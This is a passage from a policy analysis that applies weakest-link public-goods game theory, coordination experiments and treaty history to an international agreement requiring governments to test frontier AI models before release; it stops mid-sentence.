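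Real governments don't match one another this exactly. The European Union requires adversarial testing that most other places don't, and some companies put much more work into safeguards than their competitors. One reason is that testing has some benefits whatever other countries do, such as protecting a developer's reputation and customers. If each unit of testing brought a country a private benefit of $a$, that country would test up to $a$ even if nobody else tested. The game covers the testing countries would do beyond that point for the sake of the shared protection.

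### Four countries that want different amounts

If four hypothetical countries have $b = 2, 4, 4$ and $10$, Country 1 would test least on its own and Country 4 would test most.

| | $b$ | Payoff at $Q=1$ | Payoff at $Q=2$ | Payoff at $Q=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Country 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Country 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Country 4 | 10 | 9.5 | 18 | 37.5 |
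| Total | 20 | 18 | 32 | 50 |

Without an agreement, the best outcome the four countries can reach is $Q = 2$, where Country 1 stops and the others have no reason to go further. All four testing at 1 is also an equilibrium, but it leaves every country worse off than at 2.

If the countries acted as one, they would maximise the total payoff, $20Q - 2Q^2$, by testing at 5, which would raise it from 32 to 50. Country 4 would gain 19.5, and Countries 2 and 3 would gain 1.5 each, but Country 1's payoff would fall from 2 to −2.5. Country 1 would do better to refuse, and under the minimum rule its refusal would decide the outcome for everyone. Country 4 would gain more than four times what Country 1 would lose, so it could compensate Country 1 for agreeing and still be better off.

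With this payoff function the joint optimum is the average of the $b_i$, which is 5 here, while the countries by themselves reach only the smallest, which is 2. The total loss from going alone is

$$\frac{n}{2}\,(\bar b - b_{\min})^2 = \frac{4}{2}\,(5-2)^2 = 18,$$

where $\bar b$ is the average. The loss depends on how far the least interested country is from the average, and it grows quickly with that distance. How much the countries care on the whole doesn't matter.

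If all four countries had $b = 5$, their total interest in protection would still be 20, but each would choose to test at 5 without any agreement. Each would get 12.5, for a total of 50, and a treaty could not improve on that. Caparrós and Finus prove the same result for identical players in the general version of their model. At most, identical countries need a way to ensure they all expect the high level of testing, and an announcement might be enough.

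### Why free riding is less of a problem than for the climate

With a summation good such as climate protection, even identical countries do far too little. If the costs and benefits stay the same but $Q$ is the sum of the four levels of testing, four countries with $b = 5$ each still test at 5, for a total of 20. Each stops there because the cost of one more unit would exceed its own benefit. But each unit now benefits all four countries and is worth 20 to them together, so the best outcome is for each to test at 20. That makes a total of 80, four times what they provide without an agreement.

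A promise to test at 20 would also be hard to keep. If all four countries kept it, each would get 200. A country that quietly dropped to 5 would get 312.5, because it would save most of its testing costs and still be protected by the others' testing. In the weakest-link game, a country that dropped from 5 to 4 while the others stayed at 5 would lower its own protection too, and its payoff would fall from 12.5 to 12.

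When the benefits of a summation good level off, a country does less if the others do more, which offsets part of any coalition's extra effort. Under the weakest-link rule, a country has a reason to raise its level when the others raise theirs, up to its going-alone level. This is why Caparrós and Finus expected agreements to have better prospects for weakest-link goods than for summation goods.

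Most kinds of misuse prevention are closer to a weaker-link good, where free riding can return. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, gave an example with two countries that can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each gets a payoff of 4. But one of them can then cut to 1 and get 4.5, because the other's 2 units still protect it fairly well. The other now gets only 2.5, and can raise that to 3 by contributing nothing. They end up with one country contributing 1 unit and getting 1, and the other contributing nothing and getting 3, though both would have been better off contributing 2.

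The result depends on how fast the benefits level off. In a second example, where they level off more slowly, Arce and Sandler found that it is an equilibrium for both countries to contribute 2, although there are also equilibria in which one free rides. So if the second-laxest country's testing still provides a good deal of protection, the laxest country has less reason to catch up.

### What changes if the countries are racing

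The analysis so far assumes that one country's testing affects another only through the shared protection. But frontier developers also compete with one another, and a developer that spends a month on tests gives its rivals time to gain on it. Trump postponed his executive order on testing because he feared this effect. A country may therefore put itself at a competitive disadvantage by testing more than its rivals, whatever the effect on safety.

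The simplest way to include this is to charge each country $k$ for every unit by which it out-tests its rivals, and to credit it with $k$ for every unit by which it tests less:

$$\pi_i = b_i Q - \tfrac{1}{2}q_i^2 - k\,(q_i - \bar q_{-i}),$$

where $\bar q_{-i}$ is the average level of the other countries. Whatever one country loses in the race, the others gain, so the race adds nothing to the total payoff and the joint optimum stays where it was.

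The four identical countries with $b = 5$ needed no agreement in the earlier example. The table shows what one of them gets with $k = 1$ when it tests at 4 or 5 and the other three all test at the same level as one another.

| The country tests at | The other three test at | Payoff without a race | Payoff with a race ($k=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
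| 5 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Without a race, a country whose rivals test at 5 does best by also testing at 5. In a race, it gains by cutting to 4, because the advantage over its rivals is worth more to it than the protection it loses. The others then have no reason to stay at 5 and cut too. All four end at 4 with a payoff of 12, although each would prefer that they had all stayed at 5.

The countries stop at 4 because the marginal cost of testing is now $q + k$ and the marginal benefit is $b$, so the highest level that can last is $b - k$. A country that cut further would lose more protection than it gained in the race. The total falls only from 50 to 48 here, but the loss grows with the square of $k$. With $k = 3$, the countries would stop at 2 and the total would fall to 32. With $k = 5$, they would not test at all.

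Racing hurts the four unequal countries more. With $k = 1$, Country 1 stops at 1 instead of 2, the others drop to match it, and the total falls from 32 to 18. Country 4 would still be willing to test at 9, but this makes no difference because the outcome depends on the pressure on the country that cared least to begin with.

This undermines the claim that weakest-link goods are easy to supply. Hirshleifer was optimistic because a country that cuts its own effort suffers for it, so a promise to do one's part largely enforces itself. In a race, the country that cuts gets something in return, so if identical countries promise to test at 5, each has a reason to break the promise. They need some means of enforcing it, as they would for a summation good. The weakest-link structure still helps because it stops the decline at 4 as long as $k$ is smaller than $b$.

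Nobody has measured $k$, and it could be large or small. The 90-day review first planned for Trump's order would have used up three months of a lead over open models that AISI put at four to seven months, which suggests that $k$ is large for the leading country. But Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, so a short pause seems bearable. A national rule also binds all of a country's developers at once, so they lose ground only to foreign competitors. Without one, each company also has to worry about domestic rivals, so its $k$ is probably higher than its government's.

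### What changes if countries don't know each other's costs

In all these examples the countries know one another's payoffs. In practice a government has only a rough idea of how much testing another government is willing to impose on its companies. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) studies this problem, and its opening example is close to the misuse of AI. Two countries try to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to whichever source is least guarded and may then attack either country. Each country knows its own cost of guarding but not the other's.

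In a weakest-link model, countries that don't know each other's costs do too little, even if they are identical in everything they know about each other beforehand. A country with low costs would like to do a lot, but its extra effort is wasted if its partner turns out to have high costs. So it does less than it would like, and its partner reasons the same way. In one case with two countries, the expected level of protection is one third, on a scale where 1 is what a country with no costs would want. If the countries knew each other's costs, it would be one half.

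Countries can solve this problem by talking, but only if they can share enough detail. Barbieri and Malueg found that when each country could reveal its exact cost before choosing, honesty was an equilibrium and the countries did as well as if they had known everything from the start. When each could report only whether its situation was broadly favourable, honesty was no longer an equilibrium. Presumably this is because the others do more if they believe a country is keen, so every country gains by seeming keen. Governments may therefore learn very little about one another from vague declarations of support for testing, and much more from detailed accounts of what each country's tests involve and cost.

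### What people do in the laboratory

Theory can show which outcomes are stable, but not which of them people will reach. Caparrós and Finus assume that players settle on the best available equilibrium, which seems natural since everyone prefers it. Cornes and Hartley give a theoretical reason to doubt this. They studied weaker-link goods that have only one equilibrium. As they made the smallest contribution matter more, bringing the good closer to the weakest-link case, its equilibrium approached one of the weakest-link equilibria, but typically not the best one. Economists have also tested which equilibrium people reach by having volunteers play the game for money.

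Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the weakest-link, summation and best-shot rules. The results strongly confirmed the ranking Hirshleifer had predicted when players chose one after another, but players who chose at the same time got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal. Choosing in turn removes most of the guesswork, since a player who goes second can match the first.

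#### Group size

The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round, 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the smallest number anyone had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned \$1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round the students learned the group's minimum and played again. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is, and everyone earns the most when that number is 7.

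Yet *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that the students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing 1. The students understood the game. When the experimenters removed the cost of choosing high numbers, so that 7 carried no risk, 84 per cent chose 7 at once and 96 per cent were choosing it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds.

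Pairs behaved very differently. With the same payoffs, 90 per cent of the students who kept the same partner reached 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

Group size matters so much because each additional player makes it less likely that everyone will choose 7. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents. Choosing 7 pays \$1.30 if everyone else does the same and 10 cents if anyone chooses 1, so it is the better bet only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. If each of the others is 95 per cent likely to choose 7, then 7 is clearly the better bet with a single partner. With 15 others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46 per cent, and 1 becomes the better bet. Crawford calls this problem strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do even when everybody knows the rules and the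 payoffs.

For frontier AI, the experiments with pairs are the more hopeful comparison. If the United States and China are the two governments whose testing matters most, they resemble two players who meet repeatedly. Even in a group of four, each player needs only about 79 per cent confidence in each of the others. But this assumes that governments control what their developers release. If each developer decides for itself, there are many more players, and they look more like the large groups whose effort fell to 1.

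Economists disagree about how much to read into the early failures. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) pointed out that van Huyck and colleagues drew their conclusion from only seven independent groups. In *When and why?* (2025), a survey that first appeared in 2007, Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Later experimenters have found many conditions that help, such as letting the players talk or lowering the cost of effort. Still, the players in the early games failed only because each doubted the others. They had the same interests and were not racing each other, so in theory they needed no agreement.

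#### Letting the players form an institution

One remedy is to let the players make an agreement. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested this at the University of Innsbruck with 272 people in groups of eight. Some groups played with van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs. After ten ordinary rounds, about half of the groups played ten more in which players could form an institution. First, everyone said whether they wanted to join. Those who did then learned how many others had joined and had to confirm, and a single refusal dissolved the institution. Finally, each member proposed a number and the lowest proposal applied to all members, while non-members chose freely.

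This institution has no power to punish, and no member has to do more than they proposed. Joining is therefore attractive, and it removes the main risk, because a member never pays for a higher number than the other members do. If all eight players join, no risk remains. When Caparrós and colleagues allowed for small mistakes by the players, several standard theories predicted that everyone would join and that the group would reach 7.

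The institution helped a great deal, but the results fell well short of that prediction. In the second ten rounds, the average minimum was 1.475 in groups that could not form an institution and 4.433 in groups that could. The players tried to form one in every round and confirmed it in 80 of 90 cases, but only 41 of those institutions included all eight players. Even these reached only 5.63 on average. The number of full institutions also declined over the ten rounds, so experience did not lead the players to the best outcome.

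Other groups played a riskier version, in which anyone who chose more than the minimum earned nothing that round. The average minimum was 3.538 with institutions and 1.667 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant when Caparrós and colleagues excluded one unusual group that had chosen 7 in all twenty rounds without an institution. Players in this version were also much warier of partial membership, confirming 45 of the 46 institutions that all eight had joined but only 3 of the 32 that some had not.

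A testing agreement would resemble the riskier version if a single untested open-weight release made the other countries' work on that capability largely useless. Governments might then refuse to start without complete membership. An institution that adopts the lowest level any member proposes can't solve the problem of the four unequal countries, because Country 1 would propose a level of 2 and the institution would adopt it. Such an institution protects countries against falling below their best equilibrium but can't take them beyond it.

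Changing the players' rewards or their group can do more. Riedl and co-authors let players choose whom to interact with, and even large groups reached the most efficient outcome. The players who contributed most excluded those who contributed little, who then learned to contribute more. Total earnings were 40 to 60 per cent higher than without this choice. This is much harder to apply to open weights, because a country can't shut itself off from a model that anyone can download. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025) let players bargain over the gains instead of sharing them equally. Bargaining improved coordination because players could give less to those who had contributed little, although the uncertain rewards could have discouraged effort.

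#### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in these games know exactly what each level of effort will bring, but nobody knows how thorough tests must be to catch a dangerous capability. Economists at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics studied this kind of uncertainty with groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pool, and everyone lost €15 if contributions fell short of a threshold. In the weakest-link version every player had to reach the threshold, while in the summation version only the group's total counted. Players first stated how much they meant to contribute, but these statements were not binding.

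When the players knew that the weakest-link threshold was 15 tokens, nine out of ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 10 and 20, with every number equally likely, the average chance of success was 15 per cent. Even a range of 14 to 16 cut the chance of success to 46 per cent. Uncertainty did little harm under the summation rule, where the chance of success was 60 per cent with a known threshold and 50 per cent with the widest range, and that difference could easily be due to chance. In earlier experiments with a similar design, however, uncertainty had caused cooperation to collapse under the summation rule as well. The economists in Vienna thought their results might differ because their players were more willing to keep their word.

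Under the weakest-link rule, players contributed about the same on average whether or not they knew the threshold, but a small minority gave less when they did not know it. With a known threshold, 99 per cent of players gave 15 tokens or more. With the widest range of possible thresholds, 17 per cent gave fewer than 15 and 5 per cent gave nothing. In a group of ten, one such player is enough to cause failure, and the others cannot make up for it.

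When players could state their intentions beforehand, 90 per cent of groups reached the known weakest-link threshold, compared with 30 per cent when they could not. These statements were not binding, but 77 per cent of players contributed exactly what they had announced when the threshold was known, and 51 per cent did when its range was widest. A government's declaration of intent could therefore help even without penalties, provided that it names a definite amount of testing, which the Paris Declaration does not.

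## Choosing which states must join

A firm promise to test models protects people only if the right governments make it. Negotiators therefore need to know which countries would stay in an agreement and how much protection the world would lose without each of them.

### When a coalition holds together

No world government exists to make states join a treaty or stay in it, so an agreement lasts only while it suits the countries involved. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if it has both internal stability, meaning no member would do better by leaving, and external stability, meaning no outsider would do better by joining.

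Caparrós and Finus model membership as a two-stage game. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then jointly choose the level of testing that gives them the largest total payoff, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself. A country considering leaving has to take into account that the remaining members will change their level once it has gone.

When only the total of countries' contributions matters, large coalitions lose members. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this with two models. The first solves jointly for who signs, what the treaty requires and how outsiders respond. In the second, countries interact indefinitely and can punish a cheat, but only in ways they would not later prefer to call off. In both, agreements could do little to improve on countries acting alone when many countries shared the resource.

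The four identical countries with $b = 5$ show why. If protection were the sum of their testing, each would test at 20 in a coalition of four and get 200. If one left, the other three would cut to 15, because they would stop counting its benefit. The country that left would test at 5 and get 237.5, so it would go. For a coalition of $s$ such countries, what a member gains by staying is

$$-\tfrac{b^2}{2}\,(s-1)(s-3),$$

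which is negative whenever $s$ is above 3, however many countries share the good. With twenty countries, a stable agreement would have at most three members. Total testing would be 130, compared with 100 without an agreement and 2,000 if all twenty cooperated.

An agreement can attract more members by asking for less, since a country then saves little by leaving. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, reports this as the usual prediction of the classic models. Treaties on summation goods therefore tend to have few members or ask little of them.

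Caparrós and Finus proved that, for weakest-link goods without side payments, a coalition is stable if and only if it leaves protection at the level the countries would provide alone. Raising protection requires the least interested country to join, and that country already has the level it wants.

Among the four unequal countries, Country 1 would lose by joining the others at 5. If Countries 2, 3 and 4 sign without it, they would like to test at 6, but anything above Country 1's level of 2 would be wasted, so they test at 2. Leaving would change nothing for the three members, and Country 1 does not want to join, so the treaty could last for decades without making anyone safer.

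### What each absence costs

The four countries can still reach 5 if those that gain from the agreement compensate those that lose. The table assumes that members do this and shows what happens when some countries stay out. Members set their level at the average of their own values of $b$. If an outsider would choose a lower level on its own, everyone's protection falls to that level.

| Outside the agreement | Level the members want | Protection | Total payoff of all four |
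|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Country 1 ($b=2$) | 6 | 2 | 32 |
| Country 2 or Country 3 ($b=4$) | 5.33 | 4 | 48 |
| Country 4 ($b=10$) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 44.4 |
| Countries 2 and 3 together | 6 | 4 | 48 |

Country 1 cares least about protection, but the whole gain of 18 is lost if it stays out. If Country 2 leaves, the total falls by only 2, because Country 2 would test at 4 without any treaty. Before compensation, Country 2 has a slight reason to leave, because doing so raises its payoff from 7.5 to 8.

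Country 4 would match any level the others chose, so it would not become the weakest link if it stayed out of the agreement. Protection still falls to 3.33 because the other three no longer count the benefit to Country 4 when they choose their level. They also lose the member with the most reason to pay Country 1.

An agreement between only Country 1, the most reluctant state, and Country 4, the most worried, would raise protection from 2 to 4. The pair would like to test at 6, but Countries 2 and 3 would test only at 4, as they would without a treaty. The pair's agreement would still achieve 16 of the 18 points that all four countries could gain together. Countries 2, 3 and 4 are a larger and keener group, but an agreement among them would achieve nothing, and one among Countries 1, 2 and 3 would raise protection only to 3.33.

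These figures depend on the strict minimum rule. If misuse prevention is a weaker-link good, the members' extra testing still adds some protection when Country 1 stays out, and the absence of Country 2 or 3 reduces protection by more than the table shows. The ranking of absences would probably stay the same unless the other countries' testing counted for nearly as much as the laxest country's.

### Drawing up the founding list

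Negotiators can't look up a government's value of $b$, but they can find out what a country's developers can build, so capability can be the first criterion for choosing founding members.

**States with capable developers.** The list should begin with every state whose developers could reach the dangerous level of capability while the agreement is in force. If that level is the capability of the best closed models of December 2026, a country whose best developer is two years behind would reach it around the end of 2028. That country belongs in a five-year agreement but could stay out of a one-year agreement. A longer agreement therefore needs a longer list or a rule for adding states.

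At the end of 2026, the United States and China clearly need to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A five-year agreement would probably also need a few other states, such as France, where Mistral is based. Finke studies a possible treaty limiting the computing power used for training and assumes, for simplicity, that the NATO countries and China sign. That assumption is a poor guide for a testing agreement because NATO includes Iceland, which has no frontier developer, and leaves out South Korea, Japan, India and Israel.

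Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because frontier training needs huge data centres and very scarce chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The estimate of five to ten companies now looks too low, since the seven Chinese developers in *Red Lines* would account for most of it. Belfield had warned that the case would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. However, a list of states rather than companies would still be very short.

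**States that could host a developer.** If testing slows a company down, it may move to a country that does not require it. The next states to include are therefore those with enough electricity, chips and political goodwill to host a developer who leaves. By Finke's figures, the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one should take twelve. Negotiating a new treaty with the host would take far longer. The nuclear test ban took more than two years of intensive talks.

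A developer could move even faster by registering a company abroad and renting computers remotely. The wording of an agreement can limit this. Under Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each member must prevent nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control" and refrain from encouraging or taking part in them anywhere else. A similar clause for AI would oblige each member to stop untested releases from its own territory and to stop its companies from supplying computing power for them elsewhere. The more such a clause covers, the fewer potential host states need to join at the start.

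All other states can join later, when it suits them. But a country with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing by promising to test the models of any that arrive, so the promise is easiest to get before a developer arrives and lobbies against it.

Once the list exists, the most reluctant states on it deserve the most attention. Under the EU's AI Act, French developers would have to evaluate their most capable models even if France never signed. France therefore resembles Country 2, whose absence does little harm. It is harder to say which government resembles Country 1. The United States and China both have reasons to fear that testing would slow their companies in a race, and neither has any reason to reveal how much testing it would accept.

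### A small club or the whole world

One argument for starting with few states is that limiting the number of parties keeps an agreement flexible and quick to respond. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would stop AI development well short of superhuman systems, makes the United States and China the first members of its Executive Council. Other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI could join the council later.

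Theory offers some support for starting with a small group of states. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) simulated 100 AI researchers working in groups of up to 20. Each researcher could give something up to follow an ethical norm, or ignore it. If too few in a group complied, everyone in it risked losing part of what they had. Researchers tended to copy others who were doing better. LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that people should attempt cooperation in small groups, where it requires little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high. Governments don't behave like researchers copying their colleagues, and the groups in the model could tolerate some defectors. Under a minimum rule, a single defector is enough to make the group fail, which strengthens the argument for small groups.

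Evidence from real treaties supports this. Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab found that countries were substantially more likely to ratify regional environmental agreements than global ones. But regional neighbours often trade heavily and trust one another, which is hardly true of the United States and China.

A club of two states has a legitimacy problem. People in Kenya or Peru would live with the consequences of a catastrophic release that their countries could neither have caused nor prevented. Two texts reflect the concerns of countries that expect to bear such consequences. The September Call asks governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, policy makers recognise a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across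 borders.

There is also an economic reason to let such countries in. If a fifth country with $b = 4$ and no AI industry joined the other four, it would add a benefit of $4Q$ and no testing costs. The joint payoff would become $24Q - 2Q^2$, and the members would choose to test at 6 instead of 5, though the newcomer would have to help pay for the extra testing. A founding group of reluctant states would set a lower standard. Countries 1 and 2 alone would settle on 3, and the two countries with the most at stake would have no say.

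An agreement could separate the duty to test from the right to take part. Governments with capable developers would have testing obligations from the first day. Any other state could join by promising not to host untested developers, and in return would receive test results and incident warnings and vote on revisions to the standard. A large assembly could slow down a treaty that must keep up with models released every few months, so members could limit the vote to periodic revisions and leave urgent decisions to a smaller council.

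### The minimum participation clause

Whichever states negotiators choose as founding members, each will hesitate to bind its own developers before the others do. Many treaties address this with a minimum participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until a stated number or list of states has ratified it. Almost all international environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015).

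The clause changes what a country gets by staying out. Suppose the four identical countries with $b = 5$ and a summation good agree that their treaty will take effect only if all four ratify. A country that stays out then gets 87.5, because there is no treaty, instead of the 237.5 it would get if the other three went ahead. Membership is worth 200, so it joins.

With unequal countries and a weakest-link good, the participation clause persuades only some states to join. Country 2 gets 7.5 as a member and 8 if the others go ahead without it, but only 6 if its absence stops the treaty, so the clause persuades it to join. Country 1 gets −2.5 as a member and 2 if it stays out, whether or not the others go ahead, so the clause gives it no reason to join. The clause brings in states that like the agreement but would rather not take part, but it also lets states that dislike the agreement block it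 by staying out.

#### The list of 44

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has the best-known clause of this kind. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *History of the Treaty*, it takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. These states had taken part in the negotiations and possessed nuclear reactors. Small research reactors counted, so the list includes Bangladesh, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo along with the nuclear powers.

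Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified, and after thirty years the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) gives the status of the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

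The list assured every nuclear power that it would not have to accept a permanent legal ban while a capable rival remained free to test, which made signing easier. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose before deciding whether to ratify it, so even unratified signatures have some legal effect. The signatories also set up a commission in Vienna in November 1996 to prepare the treaty's verification system without waiting for the last ratifications.

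States have mostly behaved as if the nuclear test ban were in force. They have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. This looks like the weakest-link game's better equilibrium, in which each power refrains as long as the others do. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made a similar point in August 2026 when she warned that any new test could set off tests in reply. But the treaty isn't the only reason for the restraint. The Soviet Union closed its main test site at Semipalatinsk in 1991, five years before the treaty existed, and the end of the Cold War made testing less attractive to everyone.

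The drawback was that each of the 44 states could block the treaty by doing nothing. During the negotiations, India objected that the clause was unprecedented and that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by any fixed date. Because India would not accept the text, the negotiating conference could not agree to send it to the UN General Assembly, so Australia submitted an identical draft itself. A state that must test its developers' models may likewise ask what the countries leading in AI are giving up.

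The test-ban treaty has gained ratifications but is still not in force. Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021) counted 170 ratifications, with eight of the 44 required states missing. Five years later there were 179, with nine of the 44 missing. Governments have held fourteen conferences on bringing the treaty into force. At the latest, in September 2025, delegates said that new challenges had put its prospects in jeopardy, as Bjertén (2025) reports in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*. Restraint on testing is also fragile, since the United States and Russia both threatened to resume it in late 2025.

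Requiring only the nine nuclear-armed states to ratify would not have brought the treaty into force. It would have removed Egypt and Iran from the nine missing states, but the other seven all have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, almost certainly have them. Requiring any 60 ratifications, for example, would have brought the treaty into force long ago, but without the countries most likely to test. Whether that would have been better depends on what membership provides beyond the ban itself, such as the right to demand inspections.

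An AI testing agreement could require only the United States and China to join before it takes effect. Neither would then have to slow its developers before its main rival did, and no third country could delay the start. States willing to start sooner could bring the rules into force among themselves, as Latin American governments did under the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which set demanding conditions for taking effect but let each signatory waive them. A thirty-year wait like the nuclear test ban's would be far more damaging for AI, because publicly available models match the abilities of the leading models within months. Any list of required states would also go out of date much faster than the test ban's list of states with nuclear reactors.

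A participation clause also does nothing to keep members in. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that has taken effect does not normally end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to start. Negotiators would have to add a provision that the testing duties lapse, or that members meet at once, if a named state withdraws. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement limiting AI, to match the shortest time needed to build a frontier data centre. That is fairly short, as only 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in one earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

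#### What the record of other treaties suggests

The statistical evidence that such clauses raise participation in practice is modest but encouraging. Researchers usually use survival analysis to estimate how long each country takes to ratify each treaty in a set. This method includes countries that have not ratified yet, which a simple average of waiting times would leave out.

Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Leinaweaver of 55 regional and global environmental agreements. Countries ratified more often when a treaty had precise targets and a participation threshold, possibly because both made other countries' commitments more credible. This agrees with theoretical work in which minimum participation rules enlarge stable coalitions. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) offers a similar explanation for treaties in general, namely that the rules reduce each state's uncertainty about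 whether others will cooperate.

In a study of 200 environmental agreements, Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi found that tighter obligations reduced participation, but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. If that carries over to AI, negotiators would lose more members by demanding longer tests than by checking the tests properly. In a study of 220 treaties and 162 countries, Spilker and Koubi found that states whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority for ratification are less likely to ratify. The United States is one of these states, since a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999.

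None of this evidence isolates the effect of a threshold. Negotiators may set one mainly when they already expect enough countries to ratify, in which case the treaties with thresholds would have had more ratifications anyway. Nearly all the studies concern the environment, where many goods are summation goods. Most thresholds there also require a modest number of ratifications from any states, rather than ratification by 44 named states.

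Treaties seem more likely to name the states that must join when states worry about rivals. Diallo's student paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (2014), found that only one of 21 human rights treaties required ratification by particular states or groups of states. A government that stops torturing prisoners does not fall behind a neighbour that continues, so it has little reason to wait for others to join. For treaties where other states' participation does matter, Diallo notes that a threshold that is too high may keep the treaty from ever taking effect, while one that is too low may make it look pointless.

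### Who is missing from the 2026 declarations

None of the 2026 declarations is binding, so none has a participation clause, but their lists of signatories still show which governments are willing to sign which texts. The two that deal with testing can be compared with a third, the San Francisco Declaration of November, which aims to protect sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

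| | United States | China | Britain | France | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, first list | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Declaration | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Together, the three declarations list 29 countries, and no country is on all three lists. China is on none. The United States signed only the San Francisco text, which does not cover testing. The United States and China take part together only in the incident channel and dialogue.

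Most of the Call's first signatories don't meet the standard for the founding list and would join later. Many of them want strong protection and are unable to lower it. A treaty among them would be stable but change little, like the one between Countries 2, 3 and 4. They could still contribute to the parts of misuse prevention that don't follow a minimum rule, such as better evaluation methods. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore matter more than their size suggests, because a developer might relocate to either. Both signed the Call and the San Francisco Declaration, so they have endorsed the idea of mandatory testing and accepted some responsibility for controlling the technology.

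The Paris Declaration did better at signing up companies than governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are among the most capable American developers, signed it although their own government did not. No Chinese developer signed, including Z.ai and Moonshot, whose open-weight models have come closest to the best closed models at hacking. Amazon, which makes the best American open model, did not sign either. The declaration therefore leaves out most of the companies that could not withdraw a model if releasing it proved to be a mistake.

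Andy Burnham's plan to broker an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency would at least bring the right governments together, since the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are all members. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Singapore and Israel are not members, so Britain would have to invite them separately for the agreement to cover the places where a developer could most easily move.

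## Setting the minimum standard

The governments must still agree on how much testing each of them will require. Under the minimum rule, protection equals the testing level of the least demanding country. If the four countries of the running example test at 2, 4, 4 and 10, the average is 5, but protection is only 2 and the testing costs 68 in total. If all four test at 5, the average is the same, but protection rises to 5 and the total cost falls to 50. A treaty that sets a target for the average could therefore lead to more spending and less protection than one that sets a minimum for every country.

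### The most each country would accept

If every country must consent, each government will compare the proposed standard with what it gets without a treaty. In the example that is protection of 2, with each country testing at 2. Suppose a standard $S$ would bind all four countries, so that protection would also be $S$. Without payments, country $i$ accepts if

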